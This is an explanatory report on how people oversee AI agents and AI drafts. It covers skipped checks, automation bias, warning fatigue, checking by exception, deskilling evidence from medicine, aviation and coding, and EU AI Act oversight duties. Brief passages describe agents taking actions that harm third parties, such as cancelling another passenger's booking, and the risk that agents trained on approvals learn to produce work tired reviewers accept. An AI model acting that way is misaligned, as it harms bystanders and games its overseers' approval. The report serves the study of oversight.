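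Comparing groups also requires knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each group files. *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examined 114 US cases that involved lawyers and found that 90 percent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms may well have less time and fewer staff to check citations. But they also make up much of the profession, so without those counts we can't say that small firms check less.

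To estimate how often false citations get through, researchers could draw a random sample of filings and look up every citation. That wouldn't show whether lawyers had corrected the AI's drafts, because a brief with no false citations may have had none to begin with. Researchers would also need the draft from before the lawyer read it. Zhou and colleagues could compare versions of a dictated note because they had the recording and the text at every stage, but law firms usually keep their drafts confidential.

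## Why do people skip checks or miss errors, and what helps?

Lawyers can look up a cited decision in about a minute, and skipping that check can lead to a fine, but they still skip it, as do people who risk much less. People skip checks for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A quicker check helps someone in a hurry, but someone who has just found two hundred good citations in a row needs a reason to look closely at the next one.

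### When is a check worth the time?

Most checks find nothing. On average, a check pays when

chance of an error × chance of finding it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the charity manager thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the agent's budget contains a serious error. A ten-minute check would find such an error 60 percent of the time, and finding it now would save 600 minutes of work later. The check would save an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 600 = 18 minutes and takes only 10, so she should do it.

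But perhaps the treasurer and the board would do most of the repair work, leaving her only 60 of those 600 minutes. Then the check would save her an average of 1.8 minutes of repair work. Skipping it would save her a net 8.2 minutes on average, but add 16.2 minutes of work for the others. She could therefore skip the check even if she understands the risk.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give examples in which the loss falls on other people, such as a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip. The person harmed may also have no way to complain, in which case the user never learns what the skipped check cost. Of 63 public papers and documents about agents, 37 clearly described records for monitoring them, but only one clearly described how somebody could challenge an agent's action. (Systems may have procedures that their makers don't publish.)

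Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or after the AI had done well for a while. One called this a problem of discipline, because they knew about it and did it anyway. Another said they might not even notice when busy. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied also varied their oversight with risk, importance, trust and time pressure.

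Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. This would explain why people often accept an AI's wrong answer even when it comes with an explanation, since reading the explanation can take as much effort as solving the problem. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

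### Why a better AI may not mean fewer errors

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out what a person who checks sensibly would do as the AI improves. In his example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there. A missed error costs 600 minutes later, and repairing one now costs 10. Checking then pays as long as the AI is wrong more than about 0.85 percent of the time:

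5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.0085

The best plan is to check for about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and for about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2 percent of the time. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of the drafts go out with an error. The better AI saves time but doesn't improve quality, because the person's reduced checking offsets the AI's lower error rate. Quality improves only once the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

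Making errors easier to find does improve quality in this model. If finding an error took two and a half minutes instead of five, about half as many errors would get through, because each minute of checking would accomplish more.

The person also has to know roughly how reliable the AI is. Someone who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but causes about 46 minutes of extra work later. Someone who makes the opposite mistake loses only about 7 minutes to needless checking, so it is safer to be too suspicious.

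These exact numbers depend on Lijo's assumptions, for example that each draft contains at most one error that matters. Lijo, an independent researcher, tested the predictions on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

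### Cheaper checks and smaller pieces

Showing people the decision behind a change, instead of every place it affected, can make checking easier. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) call this a "semantic diff" in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. If one lookup formula changed 500 cells, the reviewer sees the formula and an explanation instead of 500 highlighted cells. In the charity's budget, a reviewer who sees "adds January to November" is much more likely to catch the error than one who sees only a plausible total.

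A check can also take little effort because it reveals little. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites conflicting findings on people who look over their data to see whether an analysis worked. One study reported that this check was successful, while another reported that it could make people overconfident in wrong results.

People can also check the work in smaller pieces. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited pictures and played a cooking game. In some tasks, participants checked the work only at the end. In others, the system also paused for checks along the way, at points calculated to minimize the expected total time.

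Suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of 10, and the later steps build on it. A person who checks only at the end must search the whole history, and the agent must redo nine steps. If the person catches the mistake in a check after step 5, the agent redoes only four. If the mistake is in step 9, the early check takes time but can't catch it.

Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5 percent. They cut it by about 29 percent when the error came early, barely changed it when the error came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Each check was 38 percent quicker because there was less to look at. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

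Zhou, Roy and colleagues measured how fast people finished, so the experiment doesn't show whether people caught more errors. The schedule was also based on the assumption that agents get each step right only 87.5 to 93 percent of the time. With a more reliable agent, fewer stops would be worth making.

### Spending the time where a mistake would hurt most

The manager may have ten minutes to check forty changed cells, at a minute each. If she picks ten at random, she covers a quarter of the expected loss on average. If ten of the cells are formulas that feed the totals, and mistakes in them would cause 80 percent of the expected loss, she covers 80 percent by checking those ten.

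*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes growing support for having operators choose the kind of oversight based on a task's length and stakes. Shi and DiFranzo would put checks before steps that have serious consequences, are hard to reverse, or affect people other than the user. This advice is sensible, but it rests more on argument than on experiments.

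It also requires people to know where the risk is, and they can be wrong about that. Participants in the study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues thought the shopping task was trivial and expected it to need few checks, but agents often failed at it. When users decide what counts as high stakes, they may also leave out losses to other people.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

A quick check does little good if people no longer take in what they see. This can happen through *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's attention to computer warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week but recovered at least partly between days.

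They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed phone apps and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

In 2017, Ancker and colleagues studied how clinicians respond to reminders from their medical software. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them, especially when the same reminder came up repeatedly for the same patient. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. This suggests that designers should start by removing repeated reminders, which add little information.

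Habituation may also explain why the Anthropic testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, although different people made the early and late decisions. The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Automatic reviewers reduce the number of requests, but that doesn't mean people read the remaining ones more carefully.

In Yan's experiment, some participants wrote their own rules and others decided on every action. The rule-writers approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they were still asked about, perhaps because they felt protected by their rules. But this comparison was exploratory, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other participants.

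### Why reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare

Signal detection theory explains part of the prevalence effect without assuming that anyone is careless. Take Ruth, the reviewer who caught 90 percent of the faulty documents and wrongly rejected 10 percent of the sound ones. If she wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, her best threshold is

c = ln(sound documents per faulty one × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ d′

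where ln is the natural logarithm and d′, her ability to tell faulty documents from sound ones, is 2.56. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, this gives the following results.

| Faulty documents | Best threshold c | Faulty ones caught | Sound ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.86 | 66% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.52 | 41% | 0.3% |

Ruth is equally able to tell faulty documents from sound ones in all three rows. When only 1 document in 50 is faulty, nearly all her mild suspicions are false alarms, so she stops acting on them and misses most of the errors. That is a good policy if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. If a miss is 49 times as bad, her best threshold returns to zero, and she should accept many more false alarms.

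Planted errors shift the threshold the other way, so reviewers reject more documents. Suppose Ruth gets 1,000 documents, 20 of them faulty, and her employer adds 89 more with planted errors, which makes about 1 in 10 faulty. If she adjusts fully to the new rate, she will catch about 13 of the 20 real errors instead of 8, but she will also wrongly reject about 16 sound documents instead of 3. This pattern matches the experiments with planted targets in visual search.

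*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that when a worker misses a planted error, the employer should respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* looks at what people pay attention to. *Complacency* means monitoring a machine less than one should. It appears mainly when people have other work to do, because they can most easily neglect a machine that is usually right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can lead people to miss problems the machine didn't report or to follow its bad advice.

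Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Both affect experts and novices, and practice or instructions don't reliably prevent them. A person can look at the right information without taking it in.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or had a hidden defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, while others misread evidence of it.

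Telling these people to be careful would probably not have helped much, since they already thought they were. They needed a test that could expose the particular defect.

To keep attention from flagging, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends breaks, shifts, and rotating people between tasks or between work with and without AI. The overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues found gives some support to breaks. There seem to be no direct tests of rotation among people who review AI work, and a reviewer who changes tasks too often may never learn any task's typical errors.

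### Giving an answer before seeing the AI's

People who see the AI's answer first may never form one of their own. Designers can counter this with a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that makes the user think before accepting an answer. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca and colleagues. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to ask for it or wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did.

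However, according to Sabouri and colleagues' summary of the result, participants preferred the less demanding systems, even though they performed worse with them. This is a serious obstacle for a company that sells software. A person who works out every answer first also loses much of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed particularly with participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing designs may have made automation bias worse. So the 2021 result may not carry over to harder professional judgments.

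*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Each of the 214 participants did five tasks, such as summarizing a news article, with a plan and a draft supplied by the AI. In three of the tasks, the researchers had put an error in the plan that carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

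The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the "what if" group missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The paper's summary says the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is easy to misread as a clear improvement over asking no questions.

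As published, the paper's adjusted analysis contradicts its simple averages. In the adjusted analysis, the odds of judging a draft accurately were less than half as high for people who got the assumption questions as for people who got none. This analysis also reverses the effect of the tasks, so that people appear to do better on drafts with errors than on sound ones. Both reversals would occur if the analysis accidentally predicted wrong judgments instead of right ones, in which case the questions did help.

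The participants had also already seen the AI's draft when the questions appeared. The experiment therefore tests whether questions make people reconsider, not whether it helps to have them commit to an answer before seeing the draft.

It is impractical to commit to a full answer before seeing an agent's work, but the manager could write down a few expectations before she opens the file. If heating cost £7,000 last year and prices have risen 5 percent, she should expect about £7,350. A total of £6,450, which looks fine on its own, would then look wrong. This takes a minute and seems worth trying, though none of these experiments tested it.

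### Taking part while the agent works

By the time a person reviews a finished spreadsheet, the agent has made dozens of decisions that the result doesn't show. Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, an Excel agent that involves the user earlier. They first watched eight people use a simple prototype. The participants wanted to question the agent's choices, see its formulas and try changes without breaking later steps.

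PISTA shows its plan and an editable list of requirements before it starts. It then stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each stop the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells involved, and can ask a question or request a change. If the change affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare the two.

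Sixteen people then did one financial task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. With PISTA, participants gave more detailed explanations of what the agent had done, felt more in control and wrote much shorter instructions. Twelve felt more ownership of the result.

| Average per session | PISTA | Stripped-down version |
|---|---|---|
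| Share of subtasks completed correctly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in the participant's explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better review afterwards. Their evidence doesn't show that better review would be insufficient, because the comparison version offered only a summary. A fair test would include a third group who got PISTA's formulas, explanations and questions after the agent had finished. If that group did as well as the PISTA users, the benefit would come from the better information rather than its timing.

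The results for finished work are also weak. A difference of 0.03 is less than a sixth of one subtask per session. With so few people and such varied scores, the true effect could be anything from about 23 percentage points worse to 29 points better (treating the two sets of sessions as independent). The count of detected problems includes ones the tool pointed out, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference. Participants said they caught errors they would otherwise have missed, but nobody tested this.

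One participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to be thorough. That is fine if the agent deserves the trust, but it could also become a new form of complacency. Still, the study gives good reason to think people understand an agent's work better when they follow it step by step. The semantic diff, which the paper recommends partly for people who read the file afterwards, also improves after-the-fact review.

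### Does overseeing agents wear people out?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the broadest case that the present arrangement can't work. It is a position paper based on other people's research, with no experiment of its own.

1. Agents can do costly or irreversible things, and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand, so somebody has to supervise them as they run.
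2. That person must follow a large, fast stream of information while trying to get their own work done.
3. Routine approval encourages quick, automatic decisions, and people don't easily switch to careful thought when a rare problem appears.
4. Long use of automation also weakens the attention, judgment and skill that supervision requires.
5. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, which would reward agents for work that tired people accept.

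The first three steps fit most of the evidence on approvals and rare errors. The fifth is a plausible risk, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

The paper rejects the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. It also argues that better tools help but won't solve the problem, because they can't remove fatigue or a bad incentive. If an employer rewards staff for how much work they approve, they will approve it quickly with any interface.

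### Checking by exception

The best reply is that people can check by exception, looking closely only when a test fails, the action is a risky type or an automatic reviewer flags something. Experienced Claude Code users approve more in advance but also interrupt more, which seems to be a version of this.

Checking by exception can help Ruth catch more errors while reading less. If she reviews 1,000 documents, 20 of them faulty, she catches about 8 of the faulty ones. If a program instead gives her 16 of the faulty documents along with 16 sound ones, half of what she reads is faulty, so she catches 90 percent of the faulty documents she sees, or about 14, and reads only 32 documents. At that rate, she catches more errors than she would by reviewing everything as long as the program flags more than about 45 percent of the faulty documents (0.41 ÷ 0.90).

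The position paper's own remedies include several of this kind, such as automatic checks before human review and rules that save people's attention for decisions that need judgment. Its position is therefore closer to the reply's than its title suggests. The remaining dispute is over whether the flags catch the errors that matter, and whether someone who is rarely called on will be ready when needed.

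The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows a strength and a weakness of checking by exception. People responded well when a failure was visible, but the dangerous errors were hidden, and if the program misses those, nobody reviews them. In Ruth's example, four faulty documents never reach her. Her employer can estimate that number only by having someone check a random sample of the documents that the program didn't flag. By Lijo's calculation, that person would have to check 352 drafts without finding a single error to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.85 percent are faulty.

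## Do people who mostly supervise AI keep the skill to correct it?

Someone who looks closely at an AI's work only when a program flags it may go months without doing that work herself. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator.
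2. The rest includes taking over when something goes wrong.
3. By then the plant is behaving unusually, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.
4. But she has spent her time watching the controls instead of using them, and skills fade without use.

Automation can turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one. Reading the manual won't fully make up for this, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, experience that later operators would not have. She concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

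She was also sceptical of logs. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her argument doesn't fully apply to office work. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a manager who finds a wrong heating total can spend an afternoon on it, look up the formula or ask a colleague. For the manager, losing speed matters much less than losing the ability to see what is wrong.

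Supervising an AI could leave people worse at correcting it for three reasons. A manager who has built ten budgets may forget how the formulas fit together. This loss of an ability through lack of practice is called *deskilling*. Her successor, who has only ever asked an agent for a budget, may never learn how the formulas work. A treasurer who could easily spot that a budget leaves out December may not bother to look. Practice could help the manager, but her successor needs teaching and the treasurer needs a reason to check.

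### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

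The study compares unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But in their analysis, "exposure to AI" means only that the examination took place in the later period, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter would look like an effect of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Venet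 Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The reason for 37 percent of all the examinations was unknown. Unlike in a seeded-error test, nobody knew how many adenomas there were to find, so the later patients may have had fewer.

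Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. They may instead have got used to the software's help and looked less thoroughly on days without it. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues gives this some support, since doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on.

### A trial that took the AI away again

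Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, as a stand-in for the adenoma rate.

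| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, almost disappears in an analysis that accounts for differences between doctors, because three doctors with fairly low rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

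This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors barely excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, and a drop from 28 to about 23 percent would still fit the data. AI also didn't raise these doctors' detection rate while they had it, so they may have paid little attention to it, in which case they had no reason to lose skill.

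Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a habit of looking less carefully would explain it better than a lost skill would. But a clinic that keeps its software would still have the problem every time the software fails.

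A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after the software arrived. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. As of October 2026, the search for *Augmentation or erosion?* had found no direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI other than the Polish study.

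### Which skills did airline pilots keep?

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time.

The 16 pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the controls, although only two of them ever practised with all the automatic help off. They did worse at navigation, where only one made no significant error. Without the flight computer, seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing if they couldn't see the runway, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Most of the pilots could still operate the old equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

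The part of the study most relevant to people who review AI work tested pilots on three instrument failures. The researchers secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such failures, so the pilots had to recognize the failures unaided.

| | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | False airspeed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
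| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Strayed off course or came close to a stall | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many couldn't work out what it was or prevent the consequences. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots diagnosed the fault, but 15 also triggered the stall warning, and half triggered it four times or more. These pilots would have scored almost full marks on a test that only counted detected errors.

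Casner and colleagues had no measurements from before the pilots used automation, so they can't show that the pilots had once performed better. They rely partly on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept their control skills but got significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of position and recognizing abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014.

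Pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots stay in practice if they keep following the flight while the computer navigates, and lose skill if they don't. The correlation fits this explanation, but mind-wandering in the simulator could also have caused the errors directly.

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested letting them take the controls for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. But the pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better with the failures than the others. Casner and colleagues think the pilots' training may have covered only a few familiar faults. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies for solving problems. For the charity, that would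 mean practising how to trace any odd total to its source, rather than memorizing that agents sometimes leave out December.

### Developers who learned a library with AI

People who use AI from the start may never acquire the skill to correct it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that was able to write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

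According to Anthropic, the developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance.

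The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But it makes sense, because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. It is also worrying for supervision, because debugging is the skill a reviewer of AI code needs most.

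The scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| What the developer did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
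| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, much the same as the developers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 percent. Participants chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so these averages don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

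The quiz came right after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the experiment is about learning a new tool rather than learning to program. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more damage than a chat assistant, because users have to think less about what to ask. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Anthropic had no commercial reason to want this result.

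### Trials in which AI use helped

Other trials have found losses in skill, gains in skill, and no difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the evidence, most of which comes from students.

In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school students, those given a chatbot scored 48 percent higher on maths exercises. In a later exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions helped even more with the exercises, and its users did not score detectably lower in the exam. In trials with 1,222 adults, Liu and colleagues found that using AI worsened people's later work without it, mainly among those who had asked it for solutions. In Barcaui's study of 120 students, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others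 on a surprise test after 45 days.

A 2025 trial of 117 students, led by a different Fan, found that students wrote better essays with ChatGPT but found no difference in how much they learned. In Contractor and Reyes's supervised trial of 211 students, those with an AI assistant scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later unaided test, and most of this gain remained a week later. Students who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

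These trials suggest that people learn less when the AI does the thinking for them. The strongest support comes from the maths trial, because it randomly assigned students to solutions or hints, whereas people chose how to use the AI in the trials by Liu and colleagues, Contractor and Reyes, and Shen and Tamkin. Fan also warns against generalizing to the whole population, since the experiments are small and the large datasets on AI use don't record what users can do without it. AI companies offer learning modes that give hints, but Fan found no public evaluation of whether they improve learning.

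### Thinking less without forgetting how

In 2025, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University published a survey of knowledge workers on critical thinking. According to Shen and Tamkin's summary, respondents reported less mental effort and less confidence when they used generative AI.

Putting in less effort isn't evidence of lost skill. An accountant who uses a calculator puts less effort into long division, and may or may not still be able to do it. She probably can't tell without trying, because she won't notice any failures in a skill she never uses. The respondents may also have sensibly saved effort on tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

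A correlation between heavy AI use and weak critical thinking wouldn't show that AI use caused the weakness. People who find a task difficult have more reason to hand it to an AI, so the weakness may have come before the AI use. Researchers have to test the same people at least twice to show that they lost skill.

Self-reports are sometimes accurate. In the Trio experiment, the developers who had AI reported learning less, and their quiz results showed the same. But pilots' reports of practising with puzzling instruments didn't predict how they would handle a failure. Surveys are a reasonable way to learn where people think they make less effort, but they don't reliably measure what people can still do.

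### Four things a test of skill needs

An employer who wants to know whether its staff are losing the ability to correct AI work should test that ability before they get the AI, because it is too late to get a baseline once the whole staff uses it. Casner and colleagues had no baseline and had to infer the loss.

It should then repeat the test at intervals, without AI and under supervision. In the first of two pilot studies for the Trio experiment, about 35 percent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did, despite explicit warnings. Fan also cites data from a learning platform where, after ChatGPT came out, scores fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. Fan recommends including new kinds of problem to see whether people understand the work or only remember the previous test.

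It also needs a comparison group that doesn't have the AI yet. Suppose accountants' average score falls from 72 to 60 after six months with an agent. If the average score of similar accountants without the agent falls from 72 to 70, perhaps because the second test was slightly harder, the agent accounts for about 10 of the 12 points. The Polish study had no such group.

Finally, the employer should test people's ability to do the work separately from their ability to find faults in it, because someone can be good at building a budget and bad at spotting faults in someone else's. In the fault-finding test, people should also have to diagnose and repair the faults, because the pilots noticed nearly every failure and still often got into trouble.

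### A design for a team of forty

Suppose a housing association has forty accountants and is about to give them a spreadsheet agent. It could do the following.

1. Before anyone gets the agent, all forty take two supervised tests. In one they build a small budget from invoices. In the other they judge 20 short spreadsheets, ten of which contain an error that the agent has made in trials, and repair the ones they reject.
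2. The association pairs accountants with similar scores. A coin toss decides which of each pair gets the agent now and which gets it in six months.
3. After three and six months, everyone takes new versions of both tests, which the association has checked for equal difficulty.
4. It compares the two groups' scores at six months, taking each person's baseline into account.

With *n* people in each group, the smallest difference that this design would detect four times out of five is about

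2.8 × SD × √(2 ÷ *n*) × √(1 − *r*²)

where SD is the spread of people's scores and *r* is the correlation between a person's scores on the two occasions. If the budget test has a spread of 15 points and a correlation of 0.7, this comes to about 9.5 points. Without the baseline it would be about 13.

The test of fault-finding is less precise because it has only ten faulty spreadsheets. If the accountants' true hit rates average 70 percent with a spread of 10 points, the test would reliably detect only a fall of about 14 points or more. With 30 faulty spreadsheets, it would reliably detect a fall of about 9 points, but each round would take three times as long.

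The association would probably notice a large loss, such as a fall in the hit rate from 70 to 55 percent, but miss a small one. If the agent lowered budget test scores by 3 points, the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in seven, and detecting it reliably would take around 400 accountants. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore not mean that the accountants had kept all their skill. The association should report the confidence interval, which would be about 7 points either way for the budget test.

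Six months may also be too short for accountants to forget much, and after that the comparison group gets the agent too. The association could keep testing everyone, but it could no longer separate the agent's effect from the effect of time. The results describe the group and are too imprecise to judge individual accountants.

People also try harder in a test than in everyday work. To check for this, the association could plant errors in copies of ordinary files as well. If accountants who work with the agent do as well as the others in the supervised test but catch fewer planted errors at their desks, they still have the skill but aren't using it. If they do worse in both, they have probably lost some of it.

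The design can't show whether new accountants learn the work in the first place, since all forty learned it before the agent arrived. To test that, the association would have to compare recruits who use the agent from the start with recruits who spend their first months without it. If it hires three people a year, filling two groups of ten would take almost seven years, so several employers would have to pool their recruits.

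## Does a log satisfy a legal duty of human oversight?

The EU's AI Act will soon require organizations to have people oversee the *high-risk* AI systems they use, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a visa. An agent that edits a charity's budget would normally fall outside this category.

The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it professionally.

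### What providers and deployers have to do

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but Article 12 doesn't oblige anyone to read them.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. These duties mostly concern what overseers are able to do, so a provider could presumably comply by supplying a working override button, even if nobody pressed it for years.

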